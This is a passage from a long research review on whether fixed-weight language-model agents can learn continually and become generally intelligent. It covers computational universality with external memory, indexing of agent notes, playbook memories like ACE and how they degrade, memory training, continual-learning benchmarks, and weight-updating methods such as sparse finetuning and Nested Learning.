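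One might hope that a model could learn how to learn by imitating people, since its training data contains so much of what they wrote while learning. Byrnes uses a simpler case to argue against this:

1. A program starts with random weights and learns the video game Breakout over a million steps, changing its weights as it goes.
2. A transformer network, as in a language model, trains on the record of those steps until it predicts the program's moves well.
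3. The transformer's weights are then fixed, and it has to continue as if it were the learner.

To imitate a learner, a language model would have to reproduce a long series of weight changes using only the temporary values it computes while running. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could find the original learning method and run it, but a real transformer produces only the closest approximation its fixed weights can compute. Byrnes therefore expects a language model to be good at imitating a student before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not at imitating the process that changed the student, at least not well enough to continue it for years in an unknown field. He says letting the model write out its reasoning first makes no difference.

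The argument is about imitation, but developers also train current models by rewarding success at tasks, which can teach methods that nobody has written down. The argument also has little bearing on an agent whose notes and programs change while the weights stay fixed. Byrnes rejects scratchpads using the example of the 15-year-old, which appeals to intuition and is separate from the argument about Breakout.

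A reader challenged him with the example of an agent that fills a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks nobody has written yet. Byrnes replied to a simpler version of the example, saying that people could call it continual learning if they liked, but it wasn't what he meant by the term. The disagreement is partly about what these agents can do. If an agent with fixed weights could write those textbooks and then build on them, it would have done what he thinks a sealed data centre of language models can't do.

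He warns readers not to infer that language models can't lead to superintelligence, and he allows that software that kept collecting new data and training the model on it might count as real continual learning. In that case, the learning would come from the training software, not from imitation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that changing a model's weights could give it new abstractions, and expresses hope for a method that combines this with the speed of learning from a prompt.

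### A missing memory that tools can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis by scoring models on each of ten abilities. In October 2025 they gave GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

They argue that developers cover up this zero in two ways. A very large context window lets a model keep a whole project in view, which looks like remembering it but becomes expensive and unreliable over weeks of work. Retrieval makes up for the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training, and also hides that it has no lasting memory of its own experiences. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that such methods can make a system seem more general than it is.

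Filling the gap would add at most ten points to the total. Hendrycks and colleagues think it matters more than that. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They would prefer to fill the gap with a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, and they suggest using a small set of extra weights added to the original network, so the whole model wouldn't have to change.

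GPT-5 was released in August 2025, but its score of zero is due more to its design than its quality. Any model that keeps nothing between calls would also score zero on its own. An agent with a notes file would score higher because it can complete some of the tasks in this category. The stronger part of the criticism concerns experiences that can't be fully recorded in notes, and Patel makes the same criticism.

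### Putting something else in charge

The third view is compatible with either answer about learning. Its holders think language models are the wrong part to make the decisions.

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, described an alternative in a 2022 position paper. At its centre is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a certain action. If sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ the action, the world model predicts sₜ₊₁ from the two. A separate cost module gives each predicted situation a number, which is high for bad outcomes. The system then searches for the actions that make the total cost lowest:

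minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T) over the actions a₀, a₁, …, a_T₋₁

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a room. The world model predicts that a quick turn will spill the water, the cost module penalizes the spill heavily, and the search finds a slower path. LeCun wants the world model to work with a simplified description, such as where the cup is and how far it tilts, rather than predict every ripple, because most details of the world are unpredictable and irrelevant. A language model could put the system's conclusions into words, but it wouldn't choose the plan.

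LeCun's main premise is that text contains too little of what people know about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. The comparison counts a lot of repetition, and people who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most. He also argues that errors compound as a model produces longer outputs.

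There is some evidence that the design works for simple physical tasks. In 2025 researchers at Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that weren't in the training data. Language-model agents already do a much wider range of work. LeCun left Meta soon afterwards and founded a company to develop world models. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. If an agent built around a language model learned new physical skills as quickly, that would be strong evidence against his view.

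Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives language models a larger role. In the "LLM-Modulo" design that he and his colleagues published in 2024, a language model proposes a plan and outside checkers test it. Some checkers are programs that can prove whether a plan reaches its goal, and others assess qualities such as style. The harness puts the problems they find into a new prompt, and the process repeats until every essential checker accepts the plan. An accepted plan is therefore correct by the checkers' standards, even if the model is unreliable.

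Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 with such a checker, allowing up to 15 rounds. It solved 82% of the block-stacking problems and 70% of the package-delivery problems. When the researchers replaced the words for the blocks and moves with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, it solved only 10%. Kambhampati concluded that the model was drawing on plans it had seen and couldn't reason about new ones.

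Later models weakened that conclusion. In 2024 Kambhampati's group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 97.8% of the block problems without a checker and 52.8% of the disguised ones. He attributes such gains to training that rewards answers a checker has approved, which in effect builds some of the checker's work into the model. The case for an outside check still holds for models that plan well, because even a planner that is right 98% of the time can't guarantee that any single plan is correct.

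In practice, Kambhampati's design is close to what the first group is building. A coding agent that runs tests and tries again until they pass is already a language model with an outside checker. The two differ when no checker exists. No program can prove that a business strategy is sound or an essay is interesting, and another language model's opinion gives no guarantee. Kambhampati's design can still produce a plan in these cases, but it loses the guarantee of correctness that made it attractive.

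### Where the views part

The three groups disagree on five points, and evidence on one doesn't settle the others.

- Computation: Byrnes's argument is about what a network can do with fixed weights and temporary values. An agent also has a store that it can rewrite, which may change what the whole system can compute in principle.
- Learning: Patel and Byrnes think notes can't carry the most valuable kinds of skill, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* holds that they can carry enough of them for most jobs.
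- Reliability: an agent that works for months has many chances to go wrong. Herd expects better self-monitoring to catch the errors, whereas Kambhampati wants a separate program to do it.
- The source of the ability: Herd's case gives much of the credit to the parts around the model. If a stronger model in a very simple loop does as well, those parts matter less than he thought, as Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" would lead one to expect.
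- Open-ended work: most tests have clear instructions and answers that someone can mark, unlike Patel's podcast. Wiblin (2026) counts the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

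## What an external memory adds to what a model can compute

In principle, adding an external memory lets even a language model from 2022 run any program. A language model without one belongs to one of the weakest classes of machine in the theory of computation.

### The limit on a bounded prompt

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads its input one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it has just read. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model with a limited context window is equivalent to a finite automaton. A model is deterministic if the same prompt always produces the same output, which software can ensure by always taking the most probable token.

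A model with only two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens can have just eight different texts in its window. If it keeps writing and reads only its latest three tokens, two of any nine successive windows must be the same, and from then on the model repeats itself forever. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million has up to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible windows, so nobody will ever see it use them all. But the number is still finite, and some problems require an unlimited number of states. To check whether two texts of any length are identical, a machine has to remember the first while it reads the second. Once there are more possible first texts than states, two different first texts leave the machine in the same state, so it can't tell which of them the second text matches.

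Every physical computer has a finite memory, so strictly speaking a laptop is a finite automaton too. Theorists usually treat it as a Turing machine because its owner can add storage without redesigning the processor. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a finite set of states and an endless tape of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right and changes state. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if the other machine's description is on its tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a universal machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that any computer can, given enough time and tape.

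An external memory gives a language model the tape. The weights and the window stay the same while the store grows.

### A Turing machine made of prompts

Schuurmans showed this with Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022. Without changing its weights, he had it run U(15,2), a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

The external memory is a dictionary, a list of names that each have a value. Numbered entries hold the cells of the tape, and an entry called i holds the position of the machine's head. Fifteen more entries hold a prompt for each state. The entry op holds the prompt to use next. The harness repeats four steps:

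1. Take the prompt from op, and stop if it is the word "halt".
2. Replace the placeholders in the prompt with values from the dictionary.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
4. Search the output for assignments, such as a new value for op, and make those changes in the dictionary.

The harness finds placeholders and assignments by simple pattern matching. Schuurmans limited this processing to what a finite automaton can do, so that the system's computational power wouldn't come from the harness.

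When U(15,2) is in state A and reads a 0, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state B. If it reads a 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in A. After worked examples in the same notation, the prompt for A gives the response to 0 as the default result, then replaces it if the current cell contains 1.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Dictionary before | op = prompt for A; i = 42; cell 42 = 0 |
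| Harness prepares the prompt | It looks up cell 42 and fills in the condition, which becomes "if 0==1" |
| Model replies | The condition is false, so it outputs the default: next prompt B, current cell = 0, add 1 to i |
| Dictionary after | op = prompt for B; i = 43; cell 42 = 0 |

Each prompt contains only the instructions for one state and the symbol in one tape cell. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, so there are only 29 possible prompts. Schuurmans tried all of them, and the model answered each one correctly. The model is deterministic, so it will always give those answers. So if the dictionary matches the Turing machine before a cycle, it still matches afterwards. The same holds for every later cycle, which means that checking 29 prompts proves the result for computations of any length.

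Other models Schuurmans tried failed, and he had to work on the prompts to get correct answers from the model that worked. Conditionals caused the most trouble. The model could follow "if-then" but not reliably "if-then-else", which is why each prompt states a default and then an exception. Another universal machine, U(6,4), has fewer states but needs three conditionals per state. He got it to work only by adding states so that each prompt had a single conditional.

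### A string that serves as its own memory

The harness in this design still looks up cells and does the counting. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the dictionary and the pattern matching. Their model works on one long string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, software adds the model's output to the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol. If the model copies the first symbol each time, the string rotates and keeps its contents.

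A mark on one symbol shows where the Turing machine's head is. Moving the mark left is easy because, when the marked symbol is second in the window, the model is about to copy the symbol on its left and can add the mark to that copy. Moving it right is much harder because the marked symbol has already left the window when the model copies the symbol on its right, so the model has to send signals around the string until they meet in the right place. In a string of n symbols, a left move takes 2n model calls and a right move usually takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that makes 200 calls for a left move and 980,400 for a right move, compared with one call for either when using the dictionary.

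Translating U(15,2) into this form produced 2,027 rules. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly when given a single prompt that listed them all. Schuurmans and colleagues concluded that the model was a general-purpose computer even without external memory.

This result still depends on an external memory, in the form of a queue. The string can outgrow any context window, so software has to store it and show the model two symbols at a time. The string also has to be able to grow, which is why 16 of the rules add two symbols instead of one. If the model added exactly one symbol at every step, the string would keep its original length and the system would not be universal. Universality therefore requires unlimited storage but not the ability to go straight to a named entry, although that ability saves an enormous amount of work.

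### Why compaction is not enough

In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) compared ways of handling text that doesn't fit in a model's context window. They assumed the model's weights, window size and numerical precision are fixed, as they are in any model a company serves.

| What the harness does with the text | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | No more than a finite automaton |
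| Adds one token at a time to a queue | Whatever a Turing machine can do with space proportional to the input |
| Adds one or two tokens at a time to a queue | Whatever any Turing machine can do |
| Lets the model read and write a memory | Whatever any Turing machine can do |

Compaction limits what an agent can compute because everything the system knows about the past has to fit back into the window. Even with good summaries, an agent that relies on them alone can't check whether two arbitrarily long texts match. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code escape this limit because they can also save files. They can run programs too, and Cui and colleagues note that a harness that can run Python makes the whole system universal, whatever the model. A coding agent's universality is therefore not evidence about the model inside it.

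*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that a transformer is computationally universal without external memory. But proofs of this kind assume that the context window or numerical precision grows with the problem, which in effect means using a different network for each input length. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that such a network with a window of s tokens can solve the same problems as a Turing machine that uses space proportional to s. A larger window can therefore replace an external memory, but only if it keeps growing with the task.

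Results about unlimited inputs might not matter at the lengths people use. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single model call with an agent on 1,300 arithmetic problems of 1 to 30 operations. The single call had to solve the whole problem but could write out its reasoning. The agent kept the expression in an external memory. One call chose the next operation, another calculated the result, and the harness put it back into the expression, so that 2 + 2 × 4 + 3 became 2 + 8 + 3. Neither the harness nor any tool did the arithmetic.

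At 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was 18 percentage points higher with Qwen3-8B, 23 with Llama 3.1 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short problems it did no better and sometimes worse, because it made more calls and a mistake in any of them made the answer wrong. With GLM-4.5-Air, mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126 over the whole set, while replies that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90.

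An expression with 30 operations fits easily into these models' windows, so the finite-automaton limit can't explain the gain. More likely, the models did better because each call handled only a small step and the harness copied the rest of the expression without mistakes. All three models are also well behind the best current ones, which may need less help with expressions of this length.

### What it costs to find a page

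A store that holds the right information is of little use if the agent has to read most of it to find one fact. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) calculates how much an agent must read by treating the context window as a page. The store has N pages, and the agent can read one per step. Without information about where items are, the agent reads (N + 1)/2 pages on average to find one, and N at worst.

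An index can have several levels, with each index page pointing to pages one level down. If each index page has b entries, the agent can find any of N pages in at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 reads. With a million pages and 100 entries per index page, it reads three index pages and then the page it wants. Without the index, it would have to search page by page and read about 500,000 pages on average.

The gap widens if the agent adds to its store as it works. Suppose it starts with an empty store, then saves one page and looks up one item per step. Over 1,000 steps, it reads about 250,000 pages without an index and at most 3,000 with one. The number of pages read over T steps grows like T² without an index and like T log T with one. Databases have used this kind of index since the 1970s. Mainen's contribution is to apply it to an agent's own notes and test whether a language model benefits.

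In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini had to find the value that belonged to a given key, such as a four-letter string paired with a random number. Each page held ten items. The model could open a page by number, submit an answer and, in some versions, ask for an index showing which keys were on which page. These are the results for 500 random items on 50 pages:

| Arrangement | Median pages read | Correct answers |
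|---|---|---|
| Random order, no index | 21 | 94% |
| Sorted, no index | 21 | 97% |
| Sorted, with an index | 1 | 94% |
| Sorted, with a scrambled index | 15.5 | 58% |

The scrambled index sent the model to the wrong page, and the fall in accuracy shows that the model was using the index. The correct index also reduced the median search from about 25,000 tokens to 1,800.

Sorting the pages should have allowed a much faster search even without an index, because the model could open the middle page, rule out half the store and repeat. GPT-4o-mini lost track of which pages it had ruled out. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, needed only five reads to search this way, compared with one when it had the index. It answered every question correctly with and without the index.

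A single list of all the pages becomes long as the store grows, and the model has to search it. Mainen therefore added a second level, with one index for sections of ten pages and another for the pages in each section. With up to 5,000 random items, GPT-4o-mini still read a median of only one or two pages. Its accuracy was 76% to 87% for stores of 1,000 items or more, and most of its errors came from copying the wrong value from the right page.

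### When the model does not look

The two-level index often failed when the store held familiar facts. Mainen replaced the random strings with one-sentence encyclopedia entries on subjects such as "abattoir" and "acetylene". GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in 90% of trials with 100 entries, but in only 27% with 200 and 43% with 500. In 22 of the 30 trials with 200 entries, it reached its 100,000-token limit, and in most trials it never opened a page of entries. Mainen attributes this to the model recognising the subjects and generating plausible answers from its training instead of following the index. With a list of plain numbers, the same index gave 100% accuracy.

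Familiarity can't be the whole cause. With the one-level index, the model answered correctly in every trial with 200 of the same encyclopedia entries, and in 90% of trials with 500. It seems to have gone wrong only when the content was familiar and the search took an extra step. Mainen used only random items when repeating the experiment on GPT-5.4, so newer models may not have this problem.

Answering from training instead of from notes would matter most for an agent whose notes differ from common knowledge. If a shop rounds its sales tax in an unusual way, an agent that answers from its training will get the tax wrong even though the correct rule is in its notes. Mainen recommends using a language model to build the index, because deciding where a note belongs requires understanding it, and ordinary software to look up notes.

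The theorem assumes a good index. An agent that files its note about to_local() under "time zones" may not find it later if it looks under "invoices", and Mainen didn't test how well models index their own work.

### From universality to intelligence

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) comes close to arguing that these theorems settle whether an agent can be generally intelligent. A universal machine can do any reasoning that a computer can do. The paper shows that Llama 4, an open model from Meta, can run a universal machine on a growing string, using a reduced set of 1,857 rules. It concludes that when a language model fails a test of planning or logic, the reason can't be an inherent limit on what the model can compute, and must be that someone has failed to find the right prompt.

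Universality can't explain why the best models are useful, because much simpler systems and even untrained networks share it. U(15,2) is universal, and its entire design fits in a table with 30 entries. In Schuurmans's proof, a lookup table with 29 rows could have replaced the 540-billion-weight model. The 2024 paper proves that a 4-gram model, which chooses each symbol by looking only at the three before it, is universal if it can add two symbols at a time. A 2022 paper in the reading list's *‘computability’ directory* shows that Python's type hints, the labels programmers use to mark what kind of data a variable holds, are also universal. Lewandowski and colleagues trained a separate code to translate the symbols into and out of a form that suited each network, and found that networks with random weights and no training could then apply all 1,857 rules.

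Universality also guarantees only that a program exists for every computable task, not that anyone can find it. In 2023 Schuurmans wrote the prompts himself. For Llama 4, an automated search used each prompt's failures to improve the next. In both cases the target was a short list of rules with known answers. Nobody has such a list for running a business or doing original science. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that getting a model to keep track of information may depend on finding the right prompt or training data, but for general intelligence that search could be as hard as any other way of building it. A program can also be too slow to use, like the one that needed 980,400 calls for one move to the right.

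The best reply is that training makes the program easier to find. Lewandowski and colleagues call this ease programmability. An untrained network needs a specially made code to do anything useful, whereas a trained model responds to requests in plain language. A trained model can also write programs, as Voyager did in Minecraft, which a lookup table can't do. On this view, training enables the model to make good use of the unlimited workspace that external memory provides.

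This reply fully answers the objection that fixed weights and a limited window are enough to rule out general intelligence in an agent. An agent could even learn in the way Byrnes has in mind, by writing a program like AlphaZero that trains a new network, with its weights kept in a file, while the model's own weights stay the same. But whether the agent would think of doing this in an unfamiliar field, and write a program that worked, depends on the model's abilities, which proofs of universality don't measure.

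## Whether written notes can replace learning in the weights

An agent with fixed weights gets better with experience only if its harness stores something useful, and how much it can improve this way depends on what there is to learn. After a year with a shop's billing software, a human programmer knows facts, such as the shop's use of London time for stored dates, and procedures, such as how to cancel an invoice without making the tax report wrong. She has also come to see the program differently, so a bad change looks wrong to her before she can say why.

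### What text can carry

Written notes store facts well. In one test in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), agents query an unfamiliar database that records the prices of electronics in cents and all other prices in dollars. One sentence in a notes file keeps an agent from confusing the two units, at least until somebody changes the database.

A list of steps or a saved program, like those in Voyager's library, can record a procedure, but recording when the procedure applies is harder. Steps for cancelling an invoice may work for card payments but not for gift vouchers, and an agent that has only seen card payments has no reason to write down that the steps are limited to them.

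It is doubtful whether written notes can replace learning in the weights for perceptual skills and new concepts. Patel's comparison with learning the saxophone is about such skills. Written instructions can tell a trainee radiologist to look for faint shadows, but she still needs to see many scans before she can pick them out. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning from a prompt probably only recombines representations the model already has.

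But a memory store can also hold examples, and a model may pick up patterns from them that nobody has put into words. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put solved puzzles of the same family into a model's prompt. The model got 86% right when the solutions were in code and 66% when they were in ordinary language. So part of the apparent limit on notes may come from writing them in prose.

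### A playbook of separate entries

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, developed one of the best-known methods for improving an agent through stored text alone. The method, ACE, keeps a playbook of short entries that goes into the prompt. Each entry has an identifier, a piece of advice or a warning, and counters for how often it has helped or done harm. The playbook grows in four steps:

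1. The "Generator" attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The "Reflector" reads the record of the attempt and extracts lessons, with up to five rounds of revision.
3. The "Curator" turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary software adds these to the playbook, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings.

The Generator, Reflector and Curator are separate calls to the same model. None of them rewrites the whole playbook, because a full rewrite can erase most of its contents. This happened with an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, which had the model rewrite its entire memory at every step. In a run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell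 to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent managed with no memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse.

On AppWorld as a whole, a ReAct agent using the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4%. Dynamic Cheatsheet raised this to 51.9% and ACE to 56.1%, with neither method seeing the correct answers. (The paper's headline figure for ACE is 59.5%, but that version had first built up a playbook on training tasks.)

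AppWorld gives an agent plenty of feedback because its code either runs or fails, but FiNER, a test of labelling items in financial reports with one of 139 categories, gives none. Without the correct answers, ACE scored 67.3% on FiNER, below the 70.7% of the same model with no playbook. When it could see the answer after each question, it scored 76.7%. Reflexion had the same weakness when its evaluator was poor. However, on a second financial test, which involved calculations, ACE improved by 11 points even without answers.

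### Memories that get worse with use

ACE avoids sudden collapse, but its entries are still a model's summary of what happened. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied whether such lessons stay useful as an agent keeps adding to and revising them. Each of the seven published memory systems they tested, including ACE, declined from its peak performance in at least one setting. In the simulated store WebShop, an agent with lessons from 8 past attempts succeeded 64% of the time. With lessons from 128 attempts, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as with no memory.

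The decline occurs even when the model draws its lessons from correct solutions. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 had already solved 19 visual puzzles without a memory. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a file of lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved just over half of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved all 19.

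That drop is probably exaggerated, because the researchers picked puzzles the model had already solved, and a few of those successes may have been luck. A larger repeat, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, gives a better estimate. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of memory updates and 38.5% after ten. That 20-point loss is still large, given that the memory was built from correct solutions.

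To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied what the model could do at each update:

| What the model does at each update | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rewrites the existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
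| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Some of the bad lessons were too general. Advice from household tasks about moving an object misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In WebShop, one saved routine kept the agent clicking to the next page when it should have bought something, and deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

Stronger models had the same trouble. The researchers gave a coding agent full control over its own memory and let it run for 400 steps. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still higher than without memory.

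In these experiments, accumulating raw records worked best, and rewriting them did the harm. These results only partly fit the view of the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), which concludes from results like these that stored state helps only when it is "governed, not when it is simply accumulated". On AppWorld, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE's lessons and at most 70% with raw records. Raw records also grow without limit, so an agent that works for years will have to condense them.

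Keeping lessons from different kinds of work separate seems to help. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair code over 12 rounds and tested each new lesson by running the code before saving it. When the agent retrieved only lessons from the same family of tasks, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of runs, agents with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than those with a shared memory and 0.055 higher than those that never updated their memory, so sharing a memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

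### Training a model to keep notes

Developers can also train a model to manage its notes better. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a model six tools and trained it to use them by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to a reward. Three of the tools add, change or delete entries in a long-term store. The others retrieve entries, summarise part of the prompt or filter out irrelevant messages.

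Each training attempt has three stages. In the first, the model has a casual conversation that includes, for example, the birth dates of two composers. The harness then clears the context window and sends unrelated messages. In the last stage, the harness asks which composer was born first, and the model can find the dates only if it saved them.

The difficulty is that the reward arrives long after the decision to save. The researchers run a group of attempts at the same question and compare each attempt's reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

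A = (r − μ) / σ

Every action in an attempt gets the same A. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the two successes and −1 for the two failures. Training then makes every action in the successful attempts more likely, including saving a note many steps earlier. It also makes useless actions in those attempts more likely, so it takes many attempts to distinguish the useful ones. The full reward also includes points for the quality of the notes and for keeping the prompt short.

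The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, including household tasks, science games and questions about Wikipedia.

| Model | No memory | Best rival memory system | The six tools, untrained | The six tools, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.1 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.0 | 45.7 | 45.6 | 54.3 |

The training used only the Wikipedia questions, so the gains on household tasks and games suggest that the model learned something general. This may have been better note-keeping, but the main comparisons don't include a model that received similar training without the memory tools, so some of the improvement may be ordinary gains in reasoning. Both models are also very small by current standards.

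*Memory-R1* (2025) trained a model to manage memory using only 152 examples. The model achieved the best results at the time on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and did well on two other tests without further training. But *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that a model trained to forget could delete information that matters for safety. For example, it might learn to discard a note about a customer's allergy that was mentioned once and has been irrelevant to every task since.

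This kind of training does change the weights, but only before the agent starts work, much as *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposed.

### Tests of learning across tasks

LoCoMo and similar tests check whether an agent can recall what it was told. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) objects that many benchmarks test recall of a fixed history but don't show whether experience improves later actions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) adds that agents with high scores on existing benchmarks often fail to adapt over the long term.

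Asawa and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure improvement directly. In the database test, an agent answers 40 questions and may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. It earns a higher reward for using fewer queries. An agent that remembers how the database is organised should need fewer queries as the test goes on. Halfway through, the experimenters rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The other tests cover software, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

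A strong model could do well on such tasks without learning anything, so the researchers also run each system with no access to its past. They then calculate how much of the possible improvement its experience provided:

gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

If a system scores 0.40 without access to its past experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. The best system's gain was about that large.

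| Model | How it keeps its experience | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in the prompt | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27 |
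| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory. The results support this for ACE and the notepads, but Mem0 did as well as the full history at the same price. The comparison also favors keeping the full history because each test has only tens of problems, whereas a year of work would not fit into a prompt.

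The systems learned a lot about sales and radio signals but very little about disease studies, where expert reviewers had confirmed that there was a pattern to find. The agents seemed to rely on misleading correlations instead. In the database test, they often held on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Adding storage wouldn't fix either problem, because the agents had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusions from it.

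*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) uses longer pieces of professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 series of five assignments each. In one series, an agent lists the bug fixes that an old chip design lacks, then uses that list in later assignments to test the chip, repair it and warn customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and passing requires meeting every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

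These scores don't measure how much the agents learned, because one failure ends a series and every later assignment in it counts as failed. Claude Code passed 66% of the second assignments it reached and 70% of the fifth, so it didn't obviously get worse as more depended on earlier work. The paper points out that measuring memory's contribution would take a matched run with the harness's memory cleared before each new series.

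### Changing the weights in use

An alternative to written notes is to keep training the model as it works. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first described in 1989. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many things.

Training a network on a new example can make it wrong about an old one, even when it has only two weights. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Training it to give 3 for the input (1, 0) raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because only w₁ affects that answer. The network then gives 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right, and training on the two examples together would find them.

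One common remedy for forgetting earlier tasks is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Other methods penalise changes to weights that mattered for those tasks. A third approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. According to the publication Transformer, LoRA works for corrections but can't teach a model an entirely different subject.

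Sparse memory finetuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits forgetting by changing very few weights. The network includes a large table of memory slots and uses only a few for any piece of text. Training on a new fact changes only the slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. In one experiment, learning new facts lowered the model's score on older general-knowledge questions by 89% with ordinary training and 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with the sparse method. Even an 11% loss would soon add up if it happened with every update.

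Google researchers have instead built networks whose weights change while they run. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change when it predicts the incoming text badly. Older contents gradually fade. Nested Learning, from the same group in 2025, extends this to most of the model. Some blocks of weights change often and others rarely, so new information can gradually pass into the more stable blocks.

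*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test of Nested Learning in which a model learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that learned only from its prompt lost much of the first language when it learned the second. A version that updated at three speeds kept nearly all of the first language.

The largest model the group trained from scratch on this design had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the design was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He noted that people still have to prepare the training data, whereas a system that learned as humans do would collect its own from its experience. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that his results were enough.

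Early in 2026, Transformer also quoted Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. Public tests have not supported this prediction so far. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights, and all 17 systems in *Continual Learning Exam* ran with their weights frozen. This is partly because a provider would lose much of the saving from shared weights if every customer's model were different.

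### Notes, weights or both

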